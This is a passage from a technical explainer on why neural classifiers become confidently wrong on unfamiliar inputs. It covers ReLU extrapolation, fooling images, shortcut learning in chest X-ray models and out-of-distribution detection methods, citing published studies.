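Temperature scaling only moves the problem ten times further out. A constant in the logits has a similar effect. If the gap is 2a − 6, confidence reaches 98% at a = 5 instead of a = 2. A rule that rejects answers with low confidence does not catch these inputs, and neither does an OOD score that uses softmax confidence alone. The RBF network behaves differently because all its scores fade to zero far from the data, and Hein and colleagues proved that its probabilities then become nearly equal. They conclude that only a different architecture can remove the problem from ReLU networks. (One later option is a Bayesian last layer, which averages over many plausible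 sets of final weights.)

They also tested the theorem on four trained networks by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until confidence reached 99.9%, which it did every time. The median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers).

The straight-line continuation can also make a network's answers wrong. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted a small ReLU network to y = x² for x between −1 and 4. A network that kept the curve's slope at x = 4 would predict 64 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. Smooth units may not avoid the problem. When Rocha and colleagues measured a network built from GELUs, a common smooth alternative to the ReLU, its error kept growing in both directions, even though a single GELU levels off on one side and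 approaches a straight line only on the other.

### Bounded inputs and normalisation

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, a picture whose brightest pixel is 0.8 can be multiplied by at most 1.25 and still be a valid image.

They therefore moved every pixel value in the scaled noise images back into the valid range. The ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on between 98.7% and 99.9% of them. The theorem cannot explain this, since the adjusted images no longer lie on the ray. The images are also very unusual, because scaling uniform noise by a factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of its values to the maximum. The experiment shows that networks can be extremely confident on valid images, but it is weak evidence of how a deployed classifier would treat the unfamiliar photographs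 it is likely to meet.

The theorem is more relevant to quantities with no natural maximum, such as time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends it to networks that predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan, which is bounded, and a future date, which can be arbitrarily far away. On synthetic and real data, predictions reached their limiting behaviour at horizons that matter in practice, such as a few years beyond the observations.

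Some network designs also keep the logits from growing with the input. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. It turns activations of 1 and 3 into −1 and 1, and does the same to activations of 10 and 30, so multiplying the input by ten makes no difference. Biases in earlier layers make this slightly inexact, but they matter less as the input grows. Batch normalisation, a common alternative, does not have this effect, because after training it uses fixed averages and is a linear step.

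Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every input. In their experiments with one-variable curves, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of normalised networks soon levelled off.

Their main proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on a regression task. The training method matters, because they also show that some normalised networks fit the training data equally well but have unbounded outputs. Bounded outputs also don't guarantee low confidence. A classifier whose logit gap can never exceed 10 can still reach 99.995% confidence.

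### Fooling images

Most unfamiliar inputs do not lie far out along a ray. A photograph of an aeroplane has pixel values in the same range as a photograph of a cat, and only their arrangement differs. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that the arrangement of pixels alone can produce near-certain predictions.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps those that a network classifies with the highest confidence. One version changed individual pixels and mostly produced something like television static. The other changed a formula that generates the whole image, and produced regular patterns. The networks tested were LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, and AlexNet, then a well-known ImageNet classifier.

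| Network | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People could not recognise most of the images as members of the class, although some made sense once they knew the label. The "baseball" image, for example, had red stitching on a white background. Removing some copies of a repeated element often lowered the confidence a little, so the repetition had been adding to the score. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that, to get a high score, an image needs only the features that distinguish a class from the others. A classifier learns only P(y | x), which contains no information about how probable the input is.

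Some of the images also received at least 99.99% confidence from a second network that the search had not used. When Nguyen and colleagues added a "fooling images" class to ImageNet and retrained AlexNet, its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Fifteen rounds of the same retraining made no difference with LeNet. They suspect the results differed because evolved images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

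These experiments used networks from more than a decade ago and deliberately searched for images that produced high confidence. They prove that such images exist, but not that a classifier will often come across them. Later results from Hein and colleagues show how much a search can raise confidence. Their four ordinary networks averaged between 46% and 83% confidence on random noise images. The average rose to 100% for all four after an optimisation procedure adjusted the noise to increase confidence.

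### Drift towards a constant prediction

Without such a search, confidence often falls as inputs become less familiar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions on such inputs tend to drift towards a constant they call the optimal constant solution. It is the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, the constant is each class's share of the training data, so with ten equally common classes it is 10% for each.

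Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, using several network designs and three types of loss. The shifted test sets included corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, sketches of ImageNet objects and skin images from patients in another country. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions usually were to the constant.

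The evidence for text is weaker than for images. It comes from a single dataset of Amazon reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only the new users' reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions towards the constant.

Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to only a few directions in the space of internal features. Features from unfamiliar inputs line up with those directions less well than features from familiar ones, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases, which do not depend on the input, largely determine the output. They measured this shrinkage in networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that the output from the biases alone was close to the optimal constant.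 The trends were similar with layer normalisation, batch normalisation or neither. In networks that predicted a number together with a margin of error, the margin widened as inputs became less familiar, which smaller outputs alone would not have caused.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they deliberately altered images of digits to cause errors, the internal signal grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. In a model that estimated age from photographs of faces, predictions moved towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they contained impulse noise, which gives scattered pixels extreme values. The model predicted higher ages as this noise increased. The researchers suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

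This drift is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks because Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis limits the length of the input vector to 1, whereas Hein and colleagues let it grow without limit. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 1,000 also multiplies the logits by 1,000. If an unfamiliar input produces a logit gap of 0.02, the confidence is 50.5%. Multiplying that input by 1,000 raises the gap to 20 and the confidence to almost 100%.

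A network's output is most likely to drift towards a constant when an input stays within the normal range but lacks the features that the network responds to, as many blurred pictures do. Confidence can remain high if an unfamiliar input, such as an aeroplane with a furry texture painted on it, contains those features. Confidence should approach 100% when some input value can grow without limit and nothing in the network normalises it. These conditions fit the results so far, but Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

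In practice, confidence on unfamiliar inputs often falls but stays well above that of the constant prediction. Hein and colleagues tested their four ordinary networks across 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar image set, and average confidence was lower than on familiar test images in all of them. But the CIFAR-10 network, which averaged 95% confidence on its own test set, still averaged 80% on photographs of house numbers. None of its ten classes is a number, so every answer was wrong, and the constant prediction would have had a confidence of 10%.

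A model can still be confident when its output has drifted all the way to the optimal constant. If 90% of the training pictures show cats, that constant is a 90% probability of "cat", whatever the new picture shows. The constant also depends on what the model is trained to predict. Kang and colleagues set up a task that gives a score of 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A standard classifier almost never abstained, however unfamiliar the images were, because its training had never included abstention as a possible answer. They then trained a network to predict the points for each option instead. With ten equally common classes, this network's optimal constant is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. It abstained more often as they added noise to the images.

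## How training leaves out features that would tell cases apart

A network's confidence on an unfamiliar picture depends on which features it responds to, and training determines what those are. Suppose a photographer took every cat picture in a training set indoors and every dog picture outdoors. Both the background and the animal's shape then predict the label perfectly. A classifier that uses only the background will label a cat in a garden "dog", but it gets every training picture right, so learning about shape can't improve its training accuracy.

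A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general, such as the background in a picture of an animal. A discriminating feature, such as the animal's shape, separates cases that need different answers. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) describe a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can bring the training loss to zero either by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, and that the problem is failing to learn chess as well.

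### Gradient starvation

A logistic regression with two features shows how this happens. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The background feature is x₁ = 3y and the shape feature is x₂ = y, so either one identifies every training example, but the background gives a signal three times as strong. The margin m is the logit in favour of the correct answer, and p is the probability of that answer:

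m = y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) = 3w₁ + w₂ and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The loss is −ln p. Each step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes the weights by

Δw₁ = 3η(1 − p) and Δw₂ = η(1 − p)

Both changes contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. At the start the weights are zero, so p is 50% and the factor is 0.5. When the margin reaches 5, p is 99.3% and the factor is 0.0067. The gradient for the shape feature is then about 75 times smaller than at the start, although shape still predicts the correct answer just as well as before.

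The weight on the background is always three times the weight on shape, so the background supplies nine-tenths of the margin. At a margin of 5, the background contributes 4.5 and shape contributes 0.5. If training had used the shape feature alone for the same number of small steps, shape would have reached a margin of 2.6, which gives a confidence of 93%, compared with 62% for a margin of 0.5. Further training hardly helps, because raising shape's contribution to 2.6 in the two-feature model would take more than a billion times as many steps.

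A penalty on large weights does not solve the problem either. Adding 0.05(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss gives the model a finite best solution, but a background feature still reduces how much shape contributes to the margin. Shape contributes 1.63 with no background feature, 1.06 with one as strong as shape, and 0.34 with one three times as strong.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. They considered two features that apply to mostly separate examples but overlap slightly. Strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. They call this gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which studied features that differed in how often they occurred. The proof relies on approximations that hold when the overlap is small,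 so it does not establish how strong the effect is in an ordinary network.

In one experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, a network was trained to distinguish the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Each digit was red or green, and its colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. With ordinary training, the network was 91.1% accurate on the training images and 23.7% accurate on the test images. A network trained on the same digits in grey reached 73.0%, close to the 75% that the wrong labels allow.

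They also tried penalising large logits instead of the usual large weights, so that one feature could not make the model nearly certain about the training examples and leave little gradient for learning other features. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. However, they chose every method's settings with access to the test conditions, which a developer would not normally have.

Psychologists know a similar effect from animal learning. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before a shock, and then presented the noise and a light together before the shock. The rats later showed little fear of the light alone, an effect called blocking. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, from 1972, explains it by making each cue's change in strength V proportional to the error that remains after all the cues present have contributed:

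ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the greatest strength that the shock can support, and α and β set the speed of learning. If the noise has already reached 95% of λ, the light gains strength at only a twentieth of the speed it would on its own. The term in brackets has the same role as 1 − p. The rule also explains a related effect called overshadowing, where the more noticeable of two cues gains most of the strength. The cat-dog example is closer to overshadowing, because both features are present from the start.

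### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be easier to learn because the rule that uses it is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. Each example in one of their artificial datasets had 50 coordinates. The first was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a boundary with one piece separated them. In each of the other 49, the classes occupied five alternating bands, which take four pieces to separate. Any one of the 50 coordinates was enough to classify every example correctly.

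Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network used by replacing some of them with values from another random example, which broke their link with the label. Replacing the simple coordinate reduced the network to guessing, but replacing all 49 complex ones left its predictions and logits essentially unchanged. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates. When the researchers removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learned to use the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

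The same thing happened with pictures. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

The preference for simple features can reduce accuracy even on test data from the same source as the training data. In another test, the simple coordinate gave the right answer for only 95% of examples, while each complex coordinate gave it for all of them. The networks again used only the simple coordinate, and their accuracy was about 95% on test examples but 98% to 99.9% on training examples. Starvation alone does not explain this, because the 5% of training examples that the simple coordinate got wrong still produced a gradient. The gap between training and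 test accuracy suggests that the networks memorised most of those examples without learning the general rule.

Shah and colleagues built these datasets to make simplicity measurable, but photographs are not divided into features with a known number of cuts. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that early demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that simplicity bias can do harm when one group is harder for the model to learn than another, even if the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut.

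### Different images with the same output

If a network ignores a feature that tells two inputs apart, it can give them the same output even when they need different answers. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found a way to construct such pairs in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). A classifier should be invariant to some changes, such as a cat appearing in a different part of the picture. Invariance is excessive when the output stays the same although the correct answer has changed.

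Researchers built a network that runs in both directions, so its internal values contain everything needed to reconstruct the image. A thousand of these values served as logits for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier did not use the rest. The researchers combined the logits from one image with the unused values from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first, and therefore the same class probabilities. The network's error rate was 29.5%, similar to that of ordinary classifiers of the time. The researchers also used a gradient descent search to produce nearly the same effect in ResNet-152, which does not run backwards.

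These images were constructed, so the experiment does not show how often natural photographs collide in this way. In a simpler test, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on values that the network had computed but not used for its prediction, did not have this weakness.

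Jacobsen and colleagues explain this with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an image x with label y, logits s and ignored values n,

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

Ordinary training raises only the first term on the right. Once the logits predict the training labels, the loss no longer favours moving more information about the class from n into s. In the cat-dog example, s can contain the background while the animal's shape stays in n.

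A follow-up by Jacobsen (2019), *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that a common defence can make the problem worse. Classifiers trained to give the same answer after small changes to an image were more likely than ordinary classifiers to do so even when the change altered the correct answer.

### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

Medical imaging is a more practical test, because hospitals use different equipment and see different patients. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network.

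A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUROC was also lower within each source, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined figure was higher because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the other images came from the NIH. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

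A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. There were other cues too, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough on its own to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each source varied.

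| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, same two sources | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on data from its own sources and the worse it did in Indiana. The first trend is well supported, but the second is less certain because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for these scores overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both sources scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained on either source alone, which had AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.725. Pooling the data therefore greatly inflated the internal test score without making that network worse at a new hospital.

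Early systems for detecting COVID-19 had a more extreme version of this problem, because developers often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this approach. They took 408 positive X-rays from an existing collection, compiled from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of the left-right markers, then predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

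DeGrave and colleagues' networks did well on new images from the collections they were trained on, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. Performance also dropped sharply when the networks were trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Using simpler models or a stricter definition of a positive case did not help. The networks responded to real signs of disease in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues conclude that these signs accounted for only a minority of the performance.

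*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that COVID-19 models were accurate on data from sources used in training but performed poorly on data from other sources. Careful data collection may remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

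Testing a model at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a model that uses these to predict COVID-19 might pass an external test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, which would work at many hospitals but fail for patients who have not yet been treated.

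### Features that are learned but under-weighted

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks often learn the features they neglect when making predictions. Their main example was Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of the training images show water birds on water or land birds on land. A network trained on these images had an accuracy of 73.8% on its worst group, where a group is a combination of bird type and background. On plain grey backgrounds, its accuracy for the worse of the two bird types was 93.7%. A network trained with no mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% and 94% on the same two measures.

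This network had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so the training on Waterbirds may not explain the result. But Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without pretraining, on images that paired a digit with another picture, as in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and misclassified every image in at least one of the groups where the two didn't match. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal features could still recover the second picture's class with high accuracy if that picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much less well with cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, the internal features were almost as good as those of a network trained without the shortcut, even for cars and trucks.

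Their remedy, based on this finding, is to train a network in the usual way, then replace its last layer, which turns internal features into logits, with a new one trained on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. The shortcut doesn't predict the label in this dataset, so the new layer gives it less weight. The table shows accuracy before and after the replacement.

| Dataset and shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
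|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background as a clue to the type of bird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: gender as a clue to hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: words such as "no" as a clue that two sentences conflict | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments: mentions of a social group as a clue to toxicity | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls because the shortcut was useful in most cases. The gains are also smaller for text than for images. The method requires someone to know what the shortcut is and to collect examples where it fails, which are often rare. Blond men, for instance, make up about 1% of CelebA.

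Retraining only the last layer also has a limited effect on a network's general tendencies. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified images by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

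These results fit the two-feature model better than they might seem to. In that model, shape was always available as an input and only its weight was too small, so refitting the weights on data where the background doesn't predict the label would correct the problem. In a deep network, starvation can also affect the earlier layers that construct features, which may be why the cars and trucks were hard to recover when the digit predicted the label perfectly.

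Most of these findings come from image classifiers and small language models built between 2015 and 2020. They include no tests of current large language or vision-language models, so they cannot settle whether scale has reduced the use of shortcuts. The 99% result gives some reason for optimism, because a larger and more varied training set is more likely to contain examples that break a given shortcut. But greater size did not help in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cautions that more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts in radiology. For example, adding X-rays does not remove a shortcut based on the scanner if every new image of a sick patient comes from that same scanner.

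### Confident errors when features disagree

A model that relies on a shortcut can be accurate and well calibrated while the shortcut holds. But calibration depends on the population, so the model becomes over-confident in populations where the shortcut often fails.

In the two-feature model, when a picture shows a cat indoors, the background contributes 4.5 to the logit and shape contributes 0.5, which gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%. For a cat in a garden, the background contributes 4.5 in favour of "dog" and shape only 0.5 in favour of "cat". The difference is 4, so the model answers "dog" with a probability of 98%. Its confidence is only about one percentage point lower, although the features now disagree. The training set contained no picture in which they disagreed, so it held no information about which to follow, and, as in Young's counterexample, more data of the same kind would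 not help.

Real networks can combine features in much the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits for a Waterbirds picture were close to the sum of the logits for its background alone and for the bird alone. In the coloured-digit experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour. The ordinary network and the network with the penalty on logits were each right 9.4% of the time. The ordinary network's predictions had an entropy of zero, meaning complete confidence, while the penalised network's had an entropy of 0.41. Because the penalised network was less certain about colour, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

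DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray. In the negative image, this raised the model's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. A change that large would raise a patient's predicted probability from one in 10,000 to 99%, with no change in the lungs. Shah and colleagues warn that methods for detecting shifted data may miss such errors if they rely on the same logits.

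## Detecting inputs that lie outside the training distribution

One safeguard against confident errors on unfamiliar inputs is to detect those inputs and pass them to a person. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors calculate the score from the classifier's own outputs or internal features, so they can miss an unfamiliar input if the classifier never learned to represent what makes it different.

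### Two families of detection score

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the confidence of the top class:

s(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) suggests an unfamiliar input. A common variant uses the largest logit instead. Unlike MSP, the largest logit rises when every logit rises by the same amount.

Other detectors use the internal features z, usually from the layer just before the logits. The Mahalanobis detector records the average feature vector μ of each class in the training data, along with a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score of a new input is its squared distance from the nearest class average:

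D²(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The covariance matrix sets the scale, so a deviation of 3 counts for more in a feature that hardly varies than in one that varies widely.

Suppose a cat-dog classifier has two independent, normally distributed features. The first averages −2 for cats and 2 for dogs, with a variance of 1. The second averages 0 for both, with a variance of 4. Only the first feature separates the classes, and the best logit gap is four times its value. The two detectors then treat three aeroplanes very differently:

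| Features of the aeroplane | MSP | D² | Share of dogs at least as far from the average dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 99.97% | 9 | 1% |
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 4 | 14% |
| 2 and 0 | 99.97% | 0 | 100% |

The Mahalanobis detector easily detects the aeroplane in the top row, which MSP misses completely. MSP does better in the middle row. Neither can detect the aeroplane in the bottom row, because its features are exactly those of an average dog.

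For MSP, the AUROC is the share of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture in which the unfamiliar picture gets the lower confidence. If three pictures of cats and dogs get 99%, 95% and 70%, and two pictures of aeroplanes get 98% and 60%, the aeroplane gets the lower confidence in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. For the Mahalanobis detector, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the unfamiliar picture has the greater distance.

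OpenMax, from *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, also measures distance from a class average, but it uses the whole pattern of logits. A picture of a hammerhead shark, for example, normally produces high logits for other sharks and low ones for baseballs. For each class, OpenMax fits a distribution to the largest distances among correctly classified training pictures. It uses this distribution to estimate the probability that a new picture is an outlier, then revises the scores of the top few classes and adds a probability for "unknown". An image evolved to fool a network usually has a high logit for one class without the matching pattern in related classes, so OpenMax can reject it. A new species of shark is harder to reject because its pattern resembles that of the known sharks. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) judge in *COSTARR* that OpenMax did not do much better in experiments than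 a good ordinary classifier.

### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that neither family of methods measures whether an input comes from a different source. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures uncertainty about which known label to give, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are for this model. Uncertainty and distance are often high for unfamiliar inputs, but they can also be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones.

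In their clearest demonstration, they trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, where it reached 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Training had given the network no reason to learn what separates a dog from a cat, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Using logits instead doesn't solve this problem, because the network calculates them from the same features.

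Li and colleagues tested how far the problem extends to larger models, using four ImageNet classifiers and three sets of unfamiliar images. ImageNet-OOD contains objects from classes outside ImageNet's thousand, Textures contains close-ups of patterns and surfaces, and iNaturalist contains photographs of living things. For each pairing of classifier and image set, the researchers trained a linear classifier on features from familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on new ones. They call this linear classifier an oracle because a real detector would not have examples of the unfamiliar images in advance.

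Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets. Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as an irreducible error for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, but the oracle's results still show that much of the information is absent or hard to extract.

Another part of the error comes from features that don't help distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis detector its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four models, it closed nearly all of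 the gap between the detector and the oracle.

The two-feature classifier shows why this helps so much. With features of 2 and 6, the aeroplane is further from the average dog than about 99% of dogs are. Suppose the network has 98 more features, none of which differ between aeroplanes and dogs. Dogs then have an average D² of 100, with a standard deviation of 14, while aeroplanes average 107. The AUROC falls from 0.99 to about 0.64, although the second feature is as informative as before.

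A developer cannot just keep the useful directions, because which ones are useful depends on the unfamiliar inputs the model receives. In one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Methods that choose directions from the familiar data alone improved detection little or not at all for the vision transformers.

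Maximum softmax probability (MSP) also makes errors. It can flag a familiar input as unfamiliar because the classifier is unsure of the label. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, contain several objects, so a classifier may reasonably be unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the logit-based scores was only about 0.6. MSP can also miss unfamiliar inputs, as it did with the striped patterns in Textures, on which the classifiers were as confident as on familiar images.

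The practical consequences are clearer at a fixed threshold. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. With MSP, an average of 66.5% did across 14 models and the three sets. If 1% of the images a system receives are unfamiliar, then out of 10,000 images such a detector would flag about 34 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones, so only 6% of its alarms would be correct.

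Some of these misses may not be errors. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an audit which found that 20% of Textures overlaps with ImageNet's own classes, so a classifier that is confident about those images may be right. But overlap cannot explain the results on ImageNet-OOD, where the share of unfamiliar images that passed was generally higher. Li and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and found that about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions passed as familiar. Those pairs pose the same task with the same three labels, so letting them through does harm only where the model gets them wrong.

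### Missing familiar features

Logit-based scores still do better than chance on most test sets. In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed an explanation called the familiarity hypothesis, which is that these scores detect the absence of familiar features and not the presence of new ones. The logit of class k is a weighted sum of features:

zₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ fⱼ

A picture of a cat activates the features for whiskers and pointed ears, which have positive weights for "cat". A picture of an aeroplane activates few of the features with positive weights for either class, so its largest logit is low. The aeroplane's wings do not affect the score unless some feature responds to them.

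Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Pictures from those six classes activated about ten features above a threshold of 1, compared with six for pictures from the other four classes.

Their main test used eight known and seven unfamiliar classes from PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects. To find the features that respond to an object's presence, they blurred the object in each known picture and recorded which features became weaker. They then measured how much each type of feature lowered the logit of unfamiliar pictures compared with a typical known picture. In the picture with the lowest maximum logit, presence features with positive weights accounted for 6.2 points of the 7.5-point reduction. Across all 857 unfamiliar pictures, these features accounted for virtually all of the variation in the score.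 Blurring leaves an object's outline visible, so the test may have missed features that respond only to the outline.

The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when something hides a familiar object. The AUROC for separating known from unfamiliar pictures was 0.67 when the known objects were intact and 0.54 when they were blurred. A picture of a dog standing in front of an aeroplane should cause the opposite error, a missed detection, because the dog supplies all the familiar features and keeps the logit high.

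Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the maximum logit would outperform Mahalanobis distance, because it considers only the features relevant to each class. On CIFAR-10 it did, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597. This result is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because irrelevant directions would hurt the Mahalanobis detector even if the hypothesis were false.

Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls it a "familiarity trap" when new classes resemble known ones so closely that a classifier confidently confuses the two. Familiar features are also easy to fake. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) adjusted the pixels of unfamiliar images to raise their logits, and the AUROC of the maximum logit fell from 0.83 to 0.01.

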